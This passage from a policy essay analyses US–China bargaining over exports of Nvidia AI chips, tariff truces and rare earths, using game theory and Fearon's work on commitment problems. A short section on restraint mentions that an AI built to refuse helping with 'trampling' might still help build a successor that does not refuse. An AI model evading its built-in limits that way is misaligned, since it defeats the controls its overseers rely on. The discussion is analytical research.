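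A sale can also fail when both governments would allow it, but on incompatible terms. According to the newsletter AI Central, American terms required H200s to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to keep their Nvidia purchases for operations abroad. A company could not obey both, and the chips got stuck at customs. *Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also notes that rules in both countries seemed to be holding up the H200. This kind of conflict is more like choosing between two technical standards than a zero-sum game, since both governments might prefer either set of terms to no sale.

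### Telling the explanations apart

All five explanations predict that both governments will block the chip, so the blocks themselves can't show which one is right. The explanations make different predictions about what happens when something changes:

| Why both governments block | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The sale harms both countries | Each keeps its block after the other lifts its own |
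| They expect different futures | Signs that advanced AI is near make Washington stricter and Beijing more lenient |
| One is more patient | Beijing's limits ease once its chipmakers no longer need protected orders |
| Governments and companies disagree | Companies ask for more than their government allows, and policy changes with their influence |
| Each expects the other to refuse | One government's offer soon brings the other's consent |

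Internal documents would be better evidence than any of this. For example, a Chinese planning paper that estimated Huawei's losses from each 100,000 imported chips would help show whether China is blocking the chip out of patience or simply because it distrusts the seller.

### What fits the H20?

Washington and Beijing never blocked the H20 at the same time, so the case doesn't strictly need any of these explanations. But it does test ITIF's inference. If the American ban of April 2025 gave Beijing what it wanted, Beijing could have banned the chip itself much earlier. Instead, it had let companies buy hundreds of thousands of H20s.

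A better explanation is that the American ban made buying the chip less attractive for China. It showed Chinese officials that Washington might cut off a legal product without warning, and it sent customers to Chinese chipmakers, so a purchase that was good for China in March could be bad for it by September. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the decision to resume sales as an attempt to return to the period before the first controls began in October 2022, and says that the hope of keeping China dependent on American technology no longer fits Beijing's push for self-reliance. If that is right, Washington may have had good reason to stop the sales in April, and Beijing may have had good reason to refuse them later. The hardest decision to defend would be Washington's offer to resume sales in the expectation that this would restore the old relationship.

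ITIF could answer that Beijing had wanted its companies to switch all along but preferred that Washington take the blame for the shortage. Sales figures can't rule this out, but they show that Beijing didn't want the switch badly enough to force it while supplies were available.

The H20 case is also evidence against the idea that each government was only waiting for the other to allow the trade. Beijing rejected the chip within weeks of Washington reopening sales.

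### What fits the H200?

Beijing's first reaction to the H200 was similar. Trump said in December 2025 that Xi had "responded positively" to the offer. In January, after Washington published its terms, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless absolutely necessary. The officials discussed exceptions for university research, according to Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the American records of approved licences were labelled "Approved, not shipped".

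The two leaders also had several chances to clear up a simple misunderstanding. Brookings reports that, according to US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, chip controls were not a major topic when they met in the spring. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the disputes over AI chips remained unresolved (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If both governments had wanted large sales and only doubted each other's consent, these meetings should have been enough to settle the matter. Conflicting terms may explain some of the delay in early 2026, but they can't explain why Beijing was still holding back most of the chips in November.

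The evidence is strongest for a disagreement between the Chinese government and Chinese companies, because the companies asked for more than twice the quota that Beijing was considering. Beijing's small exceptions are also consistent with a patient government that lets in enough chips to relieve a shortage but keeps most orders for domestic suppliers. The evidence about beliefs is weaker. The historian Chris Miller's impression that Xi was unconvinced about advanced AI fits with China assigning a low probability to its arriving soon. But Washington loosened its policy in December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the US assigning a high probability.

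Asking whether each government "blocked" the H200 hides the most useful evidence, which is how many chips each was willing to trade. Washington had licensed about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026, and Beijing was considering about 200,000 H200s in July. Taken as rough signs of what each government wanted, these numbers divide the possible sales into three ranges:

| Total chips sold | Washington | Beijing |
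|---|---|---|
| up to about 200,000 | willing | willing |
| about 200,000 to 880,000 | willing | unwilling |
| more than about 880,000 | had not agreed | unwilling |

In the first range, both governments seem to expect a gain, so by their own estimates the trade as a whole is not zero-sum. In the second, their interests conflict, and Sacks's account of Beijing's motives fits best. Washington sees each additional chip as a sale worth making, while Beijing sees it as a lost order for a Chinese supplier. In the third, both restrict sales, as they would if further sales harmed both countries.

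The upper boundary is much less certain than the lower one. Beijing's limit stopped the trade long before it reached Washington's cap, so the cap required no sacrifice from Washington, which could use it to answer critics in Congress. Because the cap never took effect, it is poor evidence of what Washington would do if it had to choose.

Washington doesn't allow any sales of Blackwell chips to China. Chinese companies want them, and will pay more than three times as much for a Blackwell server as for one with H200s. But Beijing has never had to decide whether to let in large numbers of these chips, and its answer will stay unknown unless Washington allows sales.

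## Can access to chips be traded for concessions elsewhere?

A government that would lose from a chip sale may still agree to it if it gets enough in return. The compensation can be money or a concession on an unrelated issue, such as tariffs or minerals. The Trump administration has tried both since 2025.

### When a payment can rescue a sale

Suppose that in a chip sale, the seller's country loses security it values at 3, and the buyer's country gains chips it values at 5 before payment. If the buyer pays a price *p*, the seller's country gains *p* − 3 and the buyer's gains 5 − *p*. Both prefer a deal to no deal at any price between 3 and 5, which is called the *bargaining range*. Their gains always add up to 2, so a price that is better for one country is worse for the other, even though both want a deal.

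In 1950 John Nash proposed a way to settle on one price. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the deal that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. Here the product is (*p* − 3)(5 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 4, where each country gains 1. Nash showed that only this rule meets four requirements:

- no other deal would be better for both sides;
- two sides in identical positions get identical results;
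- the units in which each side measures its payoff make no difference;
- removing options that the two sides would not have chosen anyway leaves the result unchanged.

No payment can make a sale that harms both countries acceptable to both. If, before any payment, the sale leaves the seller 3 worse off and the buyer 2 worse off, the seller wants at least 3 to sell and the buyer wants at least 2 to accept the chip. A payment moves value from one country to the other, but their combined loss stays at 5. Payment also can't make both countries better off from a zero-sum sale. If the seller loses 3 and the buyer gains 3, a price of 3 leaves both exactly as well off as with no deal, and at any other price one of them refuses.

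Concern about relative gains narrows the range. Let 3 and 5 be each country's own loss and gain, and let each country subtract *r* times its rival's net gain from its own:

| Weight on rival's gain | Prices both would accept |
|---|---|
| r = 0 | 3 to 5 |
| r = 0.5 | 3.67 to 4.33 |
| r = 0.8 | 3.89 to 4.11 |
| r = 1 | only 4, which benefits neither |

The price also depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose China could respond to a refusal by withholding minerals, which would leave the United States worse off by 2 and China by 1. Both countries would then have more to lose from failed talks, so the range of prices they would both accept widens to between 1 and 6, and the Nash price falls from 4 to 3.5. If Washington believes the threat, China gets the chips for 0.5 less without carrying it out. A threat improves the terms for the country making it only if carrying it out would hurt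 the other country more than itself.

Real negotiators don't know how much the other side values what is being traded. A buyer who values the chip at 5 would like the seller to think the buyer values it at only 3.5. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side knows only its own valuation, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade unless an outsider subsidises it. So two governments can miss a deal that would benefit both because each is holding out for better terms.

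### Paying with something other than money

Governments rarely pay each other cash for an export licence. They are more likely to use *issue linkage*, in which a concession on one matter pays for a concession on another. Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett set out the economic case for it in 1979. If one agreement would mostly benefit one country and a second would mostly benefit the other, the two countries may accept them as a package while refusing each on its own. With invented numbers:

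| | American payoff | Chinese payoff |
|---|---|---|
| US relaxes a chip control | −3 | +5 |
| China relaxes a mineral control | +4 | −2 |
| Both | +1 | +3 |

Trading chip access for concessions elsewhere can benefit both countries if each gives up something that the other values more. But if a chip sale itself harms both countries, neither concessions nor money can justify it, because both would prefer the same deal without the chips.

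If soybean sales depend on a chip agreement, a dispute over chips can end a soybean trade that both countries want. American farmers gain from soybean exports, while any harm from stronger Chinese AI falls on the whole country, so a president who needs farm votes may also allow chip sales in return for too little.

### Charging for licences

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and a comparable AMD chip to China. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and that Jensen Huang had bargained him down. The arrangement raised little or nothing, because Beijing was telling companies not to buy the H20. It was also legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 law behind the export controls forbids fees for licence applications.

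*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) describes the 25 per cent charge on the H200 as a tariff. Every H200 bound for China has to pass through the United States for testing, so customs can tax it as an import. If the charge applied to all of the $2.4 billion in Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October, it came to about $600 million.

Neither charge is a payment from China like the one in the example above. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $30,000 that cost $10,000 to make. Before counting any harm to security, the United States gains $20,000 with or without the charge, which just moves $7,500 of that from Nvidia to the Treasury. China pays more only if Nvidia raises its price. A percentage charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve more licences, including for sales whose harm outweighs the money they bring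 in.

### Chips for magnets

China's best bargaining asset is its control of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some are used in the powerful magnets in car motors, wind turbines and missiles, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began to require export licences for several of these metals. The resulting shortages threatened to stop factories in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). Also in April, Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

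In May the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs, which had reached 145 per cent on the American side. Washington then accused Beijing of delaying rare-earth licences and stopped sales of chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, China promised to speed up the licences and the United States let the software sales resume. Washington lifted the H20 ban in July.

American and Chinese officials have given conflicting accounts of whether the H20 was part of this bargain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that it was part of the magnet deal, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip". A month earlier, Bessent had told senators that chips were not being exchanged for rare earths. China's commerce ministry said Washington had offered the H20 on its own initiative. Each government had a reason to prefer its own account.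 American officials had to explain why they were selling a chip they had banned three months before, and Beijing would not have wanted to owe anything for a chip it was about to turn down.

If Washington did trade the H20 for magnets, it got something US factories urgently needed for something Beijing hardly wanted. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had asked for looser limits on high-bandwidth memory, the component Huawei needs most. That request makes sense for a government that wants to build its own AI chips. H200s may also be a weak bargaining asset, since in 2026 Washington was willing to license far more of them than Beijing was willing to let in. Memory, chipmaking machines and perhaps Blackwell chips would win larger concessions, but they would also do more to strengthen China.

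### What the truce suspends

On 30 September 2025, the US government published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. Nine days later, China greatly widened its rare-earth controls and claimed authority over foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material. Trump then threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff.

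Trump and Xi settled the dispute on 30 October in Busan, South Korea. According to Ganglani, Trump agreed to lower tariffs, and Beijing agreed in return to crack down on the chemicals used to make fentanyl, resume buying soybeans and pause its rare-earth controls. Each side also suspended other export controls. The truce was due to end in November 2026, but in September the governments extended it to 10 January 2027.

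| Suspended measure | Imposed by | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Rare-earth controls of October 2025 | China | January 2027 |
| Export controls on 16 American organisations | China | two months from 10 November 2026 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | China | 27 January 2027 |

The governments matched these extensions closely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) was scheduled for publication on 9 November. On the same day, Beijing extended its waivers on rare earths and on the 16 organisations. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports the rare earth extension, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) presents the waiver for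 the 16 organisations as carrying out what the two sides had agreed in trade talks.

None of the American controls on AI chips is in the table. The truce was easy to agree on because it mostly suspended measures that were only weeks old or had not yet taken full effect. Each government avoided new harm by withdrawing a recent threat, without giving up anything it had relied on for long. Washington's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales was a much larger change in its chip policy, but the announced terms gave the US government a share of the revenue and required nothing from Beijing.

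### Tariff cuts that leave out chips

The governments have been working on a separate deal for ordinary goods. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 they set up a Board of Trade, which released two lists of products in late September, each covering about $30 billion of annual trade. *US and China release reciprocal $30 billion product lists for tariff cuts* (Chan and Leung, 2026) reports 1,619 American items, including farm goods, timber and medical equipment, and 77 categories of Chinese goods, such as fireworks, tableware and soccer balls. The lists exclude chips, electric vehicles and batteries.

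Accounts differ on how far the deal has progressed. According to China Daily's *Sino-US trade gets reciprocal tariff cut boost* (2026), China's commerce ministry said that tariffs on around 90 per cent of the listed goods would fall to the standard rates that most trading partners pay. Both sides would cut them at the same time, once each had finished its domestic procedures. But IANS's *US-China tariff plan covers $30 billion each way* (2026) notes that the framework itself gave no date or rate, and that neither government had yet announced a reduction. After the leaders met in November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still described the tariff deal as unfinished.

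The savings from tariff cuts are small compared with the chip trade. Cutting tariffs by ten percentage points on $30 billion of goods would save importers $3 billion a year. Chinese companies ordered more than $30 billion worth of a single Nvidia graphics card model in 2026.

Keeping chips out of these talks lets the two countries settle easier issues without waiting for agreement on harder ones. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was much simpler to advance than AI or semiconductor controls, and that early results could build trust. But once a country has traded a concession for lower tariffs on toys, it can't offer the same concession for a chip agreement. Bessent seemed to want a larger package in September, when he said he had met his Chinese counterpart to see "if we could do a bigger deal". He also complained that China was buying the promised 25 million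 tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products, according to ChinaTechNews's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

### What Shenzhen left open and what Miami might settle

The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November. On 16 November Washington issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centres, and on 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

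Caputo and Curi report that Lutnick warned Trump on 5 November that new curbs would "start a trade war with China". The other officials in the room answered that China was already doing what he feared. One of them, Bessent, had described the H20 controls as a negotiating chip the year before but now wanted tighter controls.

The rule may not have been meant to give Washington something new to bargain with in Shenzhen, though its timing might suggest that. Trump had already approved action against the diversion of Nvidia chips in May and August, and Lutnick's department had delayed it both times. The spy scandal around Huang then made further delay embarrassing. Easing the rule would still be a more valuable concession than offering more H200s, because the rule took away computing power that Chinese companies were eager to rent. But Bessent did not offer to relax any restrictions after the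 summit. He said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no further limits on older chips were needed, as PBS News reported in *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

China's commerce ministry said that the new rule on rented chips departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Shenzhen summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology (EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026). The unresolved matters included the chip rule, the future of China's mineral controls, and the terms for extending the truce.

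Yet on 24 November, eight days after the American rule, Beijing extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium and related materials by two months (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). The trade war Lutnick predicted had not started by 5 December, but that is only weak evidence that he was wrong, because Beijing can retaliate in January by letting its suspensions lapse.

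Trump and Xi will have another chance to talk at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend (RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). The G20 has no authority over either country's export controls, so the summit itself is unlikely to settle them. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had cut back the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

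Nothing announced by 5 December commits the United States and China to a decision about chips at the Miami summit. The most pressing item is the truce, which expires less than four weeks after the summit. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the main issue was what conditions would have to be met to extend it, and that negotiations might run up to the deadline. Bargainers in laboratory experiments also tend to settle late. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found in 1988 that pairs reached a large share of their agreements in the last seconds allowed. The lack of a deal in Miami would therefore be weak evidence about whether there will be one in January.

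### Should security controls be for sale?

People who favour bargaining argue that leverage is worth nothing unless it is used, and that Washington should sell early because chip controls lose value as Chinese chips improve. If the sale in the first example were worth 5 to China this year, 4 next year and 3 the year after, the American gain from a Nash bargain would fall from 1 to 0.5 and then to nothing. Washington also had a practical reason to bargain in the spring of 2025, because factories were running short of magnets, and new mines and refineries would take years to build.

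A control that keeps chips from a rival's military is useful for as long as it stays in force, but this argument counts only what the control can be traded for. The harm from selling may also shrink as Chinese chips improve, because an H200 is less useful to a country that can make a similar chip. If that harm fell as quickly as China's gain from buying, Washington would lose nothing by waiting.

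Opponents of bargaining worry that it would weaken controls both in America and among its allies. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected in August 2025 that the 15 per cent share would encourage the government to license harmful technology. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, said that putting a price on security concerns would signal to China and to America's allies that they were negotiable. Allies matter because the Netherlands and Japan also restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. These limits reduce their companies' revenue, and both governments will find them harder to defend at home if Washington trades its own controls for soybean purchases.

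A government that is known to bargain also gives its rival a reason to acquire threats. In the earlier example, China's ability to withhold minerals improved its price by 0.5, so if that ability costs 0.3, it is worth building. If the United States then spends 0.3 on an equally damaging threat, the two threats cancel out, the price returns to 4, and each country gains 0.7 instead of 1. If Washington had convinced Beijing from the start that it would never trade chip controls, China would have had less reason to spend the money.

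China's rare-earth controls of April 2025 were followed by American concessions in June and July, and its wider controls in October helped to get the Affiliates Rule suspended, so Beijing has good reason to conclude that such pressure works. But it was building this leverage before Washington offered to trade any chip control. It banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. The American controls themselves seem to have provoked the ban, so refusing to bargain over them would not have prevented it. China can also use its minerals to resist tariffs, which gives it a reason to keep the threat even if Washington never negotiates over chips.

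Treating an export as "not for sale" makes sense when no plausible offer could outweigh the harm. No soybean purchase or tariff cut would justify an export that let a rival disarm the American nuclear deterrent, but refusing every offer would be wasteful if the export would only slightly improve a shopping app. Most of the argument over the H200 is about where it falls between these cases, and supporters and opponents of selling it often disagree about the harm when they appear to disagree about whether to bargain.

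China faces the same tension. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, described the November suspension of the gallium ban as a sign of "goodwill and flexibility", but also said that the controls protect national security (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Beijing has partly resolved this by suspending the general ban on selling these materials to the United States while keeping a separate ban on sales to American military users. Washington can write a similar distinction into a chip licence, but it is harder to enforce because the same chip can serve both civilian and military uses.

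## Why is it hard for either country to make its promises believed?

A trade of chips for concessions works only if both governments keep their word after getting what they wanted. The deals so far have needed little trust because most suspend recent measures for a few months at a time. A larger bargain, such as years of steady chip supply in return for limits on how China uses the chips, would need promises that each side might later benefit from breaking.

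A *commitment problem* exists when a deal that both sides want fails because one of them would later have reason to break it. The idea comes from the study of war. War destroys lives and wealth, so two countries could both do better by agreeing on its likely result without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why rational governments sometimes fail to do this, and finds two convincing answers. Each side may know things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and have reason to bluff about them. Or the sides may agree about all the facts and still face a commitment problem, because no authority above them can enforce a deal.

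### A deal that the stronger side would break

Suppose countries A and B have to divide something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. Either can start a fight in either year. A fight destroys a tenth of everything still to be divided, and the winner takes the rest. A is growing stronger, so its chance of winning rises from 30 per cent this year to 90 per cent next year.

If they fight this year, 180 is left. A can expect 0.3 × 180 = 54 and B can expect 0.7 × 180 = 126. Both would do better if A got 35 and B got 65 each year. But next year A could expect 0.9 × 90 = 81 from a fight, so it would no longer settle for 35, and B could get at most 19. Even if A gave up the whole 100 this year, B would get at most 119 over the two years, less than the 126 it can expect from fighting now.

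| | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Fight this year | 54 | 126 |
| Split each year 35–65 | 70 | 130 |
| The most A can credibly offer B | 81 | 119 |

B therefore attacks this year, although both countries prefer the 35–65 split. A may be sincere when it proposes that split, and would gain if it could bind itself to it. Fearon stresses that the declining side in such cases fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it also expects to be attacked. In 1914, Russia might have liked to promise Germany and Austria that it would hold back in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push harder there.

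*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power is enough to cause this kind of failure. Bargaining breaks down if the amount one side can secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than both sides together would save by not fighting. In the example, A's amount grows by 27, from 54 to 81, while avoiding the fight saves only 20. If A's chance of winning rose only to 80 per cent, its amount would grow by 18, and A could offer B up to 128 over the two years, just enough to prevent the attack.

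Gradual shifts in military power are less dangerous than sudden ones. Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which two countries bargain over territory that also helps them fight. They never go to war if each small concession changes the military balance only slightly. The danger comes from territory such as a mountain pass, which shifts the balance all at once when it changes hands.

Whether a preventive war makes sense also depends on how much it would destroy. If both sides are patient and war destroys a share *d* of what they are fighting over, Powell's model predicts a preventive war only when the chance of victory shifts by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). When war destroys a tenth, the shift must be more than about 11 percentage points. When it destroys half, the shift would have to be more than 100 points, which is impossible. A nuclear war would probably destroy more than half of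 what the United States and China could be fighting over. In this model, a preventive attack would therefore make sense only if AI made war much less destructive and also shifted the chance of victory.

Chips are a source of power, so a chip sale can make each country fear that the other will use what it gains to press for more. The sale gives China computing power and gives Washington influence. Finland had a similar fear in 1939, when it refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to make further demands.

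### Washington's promise to keep selling

The earlier example of Chinese companies choosing between American and domestic chips shows a commitment problem. The companies earn 100 with both kinds of chip, 60 if Beijing bans American ones from the start, and 40 if Washington cuts them off later. If Washington kept a promise never to demand more than 20 for continued supply, the companies would keep at least 80, and both countries would do better than under a ban. But after Chinese chipmakers had lost their orders, Washington could demand up to 60, leaving the companies with only 40. If Beijing expects that, it will choose the ban, which leaves them with 60.

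Chinese commentators cite the H20 as their main reason for doubting American promises. Wang and Delach call it the "clearest proof that access granted today can be quickly withdrawn tomorrow". The United States banned the H20 in April 2025 even though the chip complied with American rules, as it had banned the compliant A800 and H800 in 2023. Allowing the H20 again in July did not restore confidence, because a policy that had changed twice in about three months could easily change again.

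Beijing also has a reason to exaggerate the problem, since distrust of American suppliers helps it steer orders to domestic ones. Chinese companies, which have their own money at stake, kept asking for more H200s than their government would allow. But buying a chip that will keep working after a ban requires little trust in Washington, far less than renting computing abroad for years or planning around Nvidia's next generation.

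The events of 2026 gave them little reassurance. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. A successor could slow those approvals down. In November Washington restricted rented computing, and a day later Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, as AsiaOne reported. Nvidia gave no reason, so the halt is not evidence that Washington broke its word, but it showed Chinese buyers that an American licence does not guarantee delivery. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

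A firmer promise would be difficult to write. A president can change export rules without Congress, and no president or Congress can bind the next one. Washington would also want to stop sales in some circumstances, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Any sensible promise would therefore need a national security exception, which officials could use to justify almost any ban.

### Beijing's promise to keep the chips civilian

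China's government could promise that its armed forces won't use chips sold to Alibaba or Tencent. It might mean it in peacetime but still want the chips badly in a war. American licences require buyers to screen their customers, but Beijing could order a company to ignore that condition, and Washington could not take the chips back.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether China was keeping its promise. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five essays commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In one, Miles Brundage writes that outward signs probably won't show whether computing power is serving civilian or military purposes, though technical checks might eventually help. In another, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for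 arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected that inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. China would have good reason to refuse such inspections even if it were keeping its promise, so a refusal would not be strong evidence of cheating.

Watching the chips would not be enough anyway, because a company could train a model on H200s for civilian customers, and the army could then copy the model and run it on Chinese chips. The promise would have to cover the models trained on the chips as well as the chips themselves.

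Measures that make China's promise easier to believe can make Washington's harder to believe. Brundage suggests making access to chips depend on compliance with agreed standards, with remote shutdown as a possible penalty. Washington could then punish military use, but it could also disable civilian chips during a trade dispute. Delivering several years' supply at once would have the opposite effect. China would not have to trust Washington to keep selling, but Washington could no longer punish misuse by withholding the next shipment.

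### A promise not to exploit a lead in AI

The hardest promise to make believable is about what a country would do if its AI were far ahead of its rival's. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. They start from the fear that AI could give one country a *decisive strategic advantage*, which would let it get its way on everything that matters indefinitely. They doubt that AI would necessarily provide this advantage, but a rival that expected it to might start a war to prevent it.

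Patell and Guest use *restraint* to mean deciding not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if AI would make that easy. They call the threatened act "trampling". A restrained United States could still build the most advanced AI and keep its lead. They justify restraint by America's own interest in avoiding a war, rather than by any benefit to its adversaries.

Two problems make either country's promises hard to believe. The *power shift problem* is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may seem trivial once AI has made it much richer and stronger. The *type shift problem* is that a government with peaceful intentions may lose them, either because new leaders take over or because gaining great power changes the current ones.

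Patell and Guest then assess four kinds of costly signal, along with actions that would make trampling impossible:

| Mechanism | Possible example | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: a cost paid only if the promise is broken | A public pledge | Useful, but damage to reputation is probably too small a penalty |
| Sunk costs: paid now, whatever happens later | Research on making AI follow published rules | Poorly suited, because an aggressive government would pay too |
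| Instalment costs: paid later, whatever happens | Continued spending on that research | The same weakness |
| Reducible costs: paid now and recovered by keeping the promise | Assets held by a third party | Among the more promising, if the cost can be made large enough |
| Foreclosure guarantees: trampling becomes impossible | AI that cannot or will not help with it | Complete reassurance if rivals believe it, but technically unsolved |

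Sunk costs are a weak way to prove restraint, because an aggressive government gains even more from being trusted. Suppose a war would cost the United States 20, and trampling its rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 20 to prevent the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also get the chance to trample its rival. So if the United States pays 20 or less, its rival can't tell which kind of government it faces.

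If the penalty for breaking the promise were at least 100, even the aggressive government would have no reason to trample anyone, so the rival would not need to know which kind of government it faced. But no public pledge is likely to carry so large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to.

The type shift problem also has a threshold. If the rival would lose 20 in a war and 100 by being trampled, it will hold back from war only while it thinks the chance of being trampled is 20 per cent or less.

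### What Washington could do now, and later

Patell and Guest propose several measures that need no technical breakthrough, because they think several weak signals might be enough together. One is regular diplomacy, which is weak evidence of a country's intentions because it requires little sacrifice, but can show whether a rival's view of American intentions is changing. Another is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents describing how developers want their AI to behave. The government could also make these rules harder to change for its own systems and appoint military leaders with a record of caution.

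Other measures would strengthen Congress. The Pentagon protects its most secret weapons through special access programmes, and the defence secretary can limit what Congress learns about some of them. Patell and Guest suggest ending that power for weapons developed with AI. They also suggest consulting Congress before any first strike, and closing gaps in the law that let presidents delay telling lawmakers about covert operations. Some of these steps could backfire, since new rules for AI-derived weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were close.

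Three further proposals are much more speculative. Under an *escrow* arrangement, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. *Active shields* would be weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. *Automatic degradation* would disable important American assets, such as military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest think Washington would be very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

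They leave several large problems open. Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse certain requests reliably, or prove to a rival that no secret system exists. An AI that refused to help with trampling might still help build a successor that didn't refuse, or invent something people could use as a weapon. An active shield would need to recognise a real attack even when one side tried to fool it. It's also unclear how large an escrow would have to be, or how to keep a rival from demanding ever more promises.

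Their conclusion depends on what the rival believes. If the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it to trample the rival, reassurance is difficult, though a major policy effort combined with technical breakthroughs might achieve it. A more realistic rival would doubt both points and might expect to catch up later, so a partly believable promise could be enough to prevent an attack. This argument is reasonable, but uncertainty can also make reassurance harder, because a rival that can't judge American AI will have trouble judging the safeguards on it.

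The package also suits the United States better than China. Congress can sometimes make it harder for a president to break a promise, whereas China's legislature and courts answer to the Communist Party. If China took the lead, it would have fewer domestic ways to hold its leaders to their promises. Patell and Guest leave it to future research to work out how other countries could show restraint.

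### How much could the leader do?

Fearon is less worried about AI than his theory of war might suggest. In an essay for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even vastly superhuman AI would be unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A successful first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full. The defender could make a strike harder by using decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or moving its weapons at random.

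Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve, partly because a nuclear weapon doesn't have to arrive on a missile. A country that feared losing its deterrent could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities. Russia has developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea's economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. By the same reasoning, AI could make the United States much richer than China without making it able to conquer China. If Fearon is right, the leading country has less power to give up, and its rival needs less reassurance.

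*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic. It uses Fearon's 1995 theory to argue that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one country approaches superintelligence. Both views accept that a large enough shift in military power could cause a war, and they differ mainly over how large a shift AI would bring.

Fearon's argument is strongest when it concerns national survival. He accepts that AI could help a country seize less vital territory, and could give China an early advantage in an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that a lead might weaken a rival's deterrent until the rival adapted its forces. He worries less about a planned attack in that period than about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. New submarines and launchers take years to build, so the period could be long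 if AI advanced quickly.

Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike was technically impossible. But he also notes that China might be content to let the United States develop the technology first, then steal what it could and put it to use faster. A government with that plan would have little reason to start a war over the American lead.

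### Which remedies are available?

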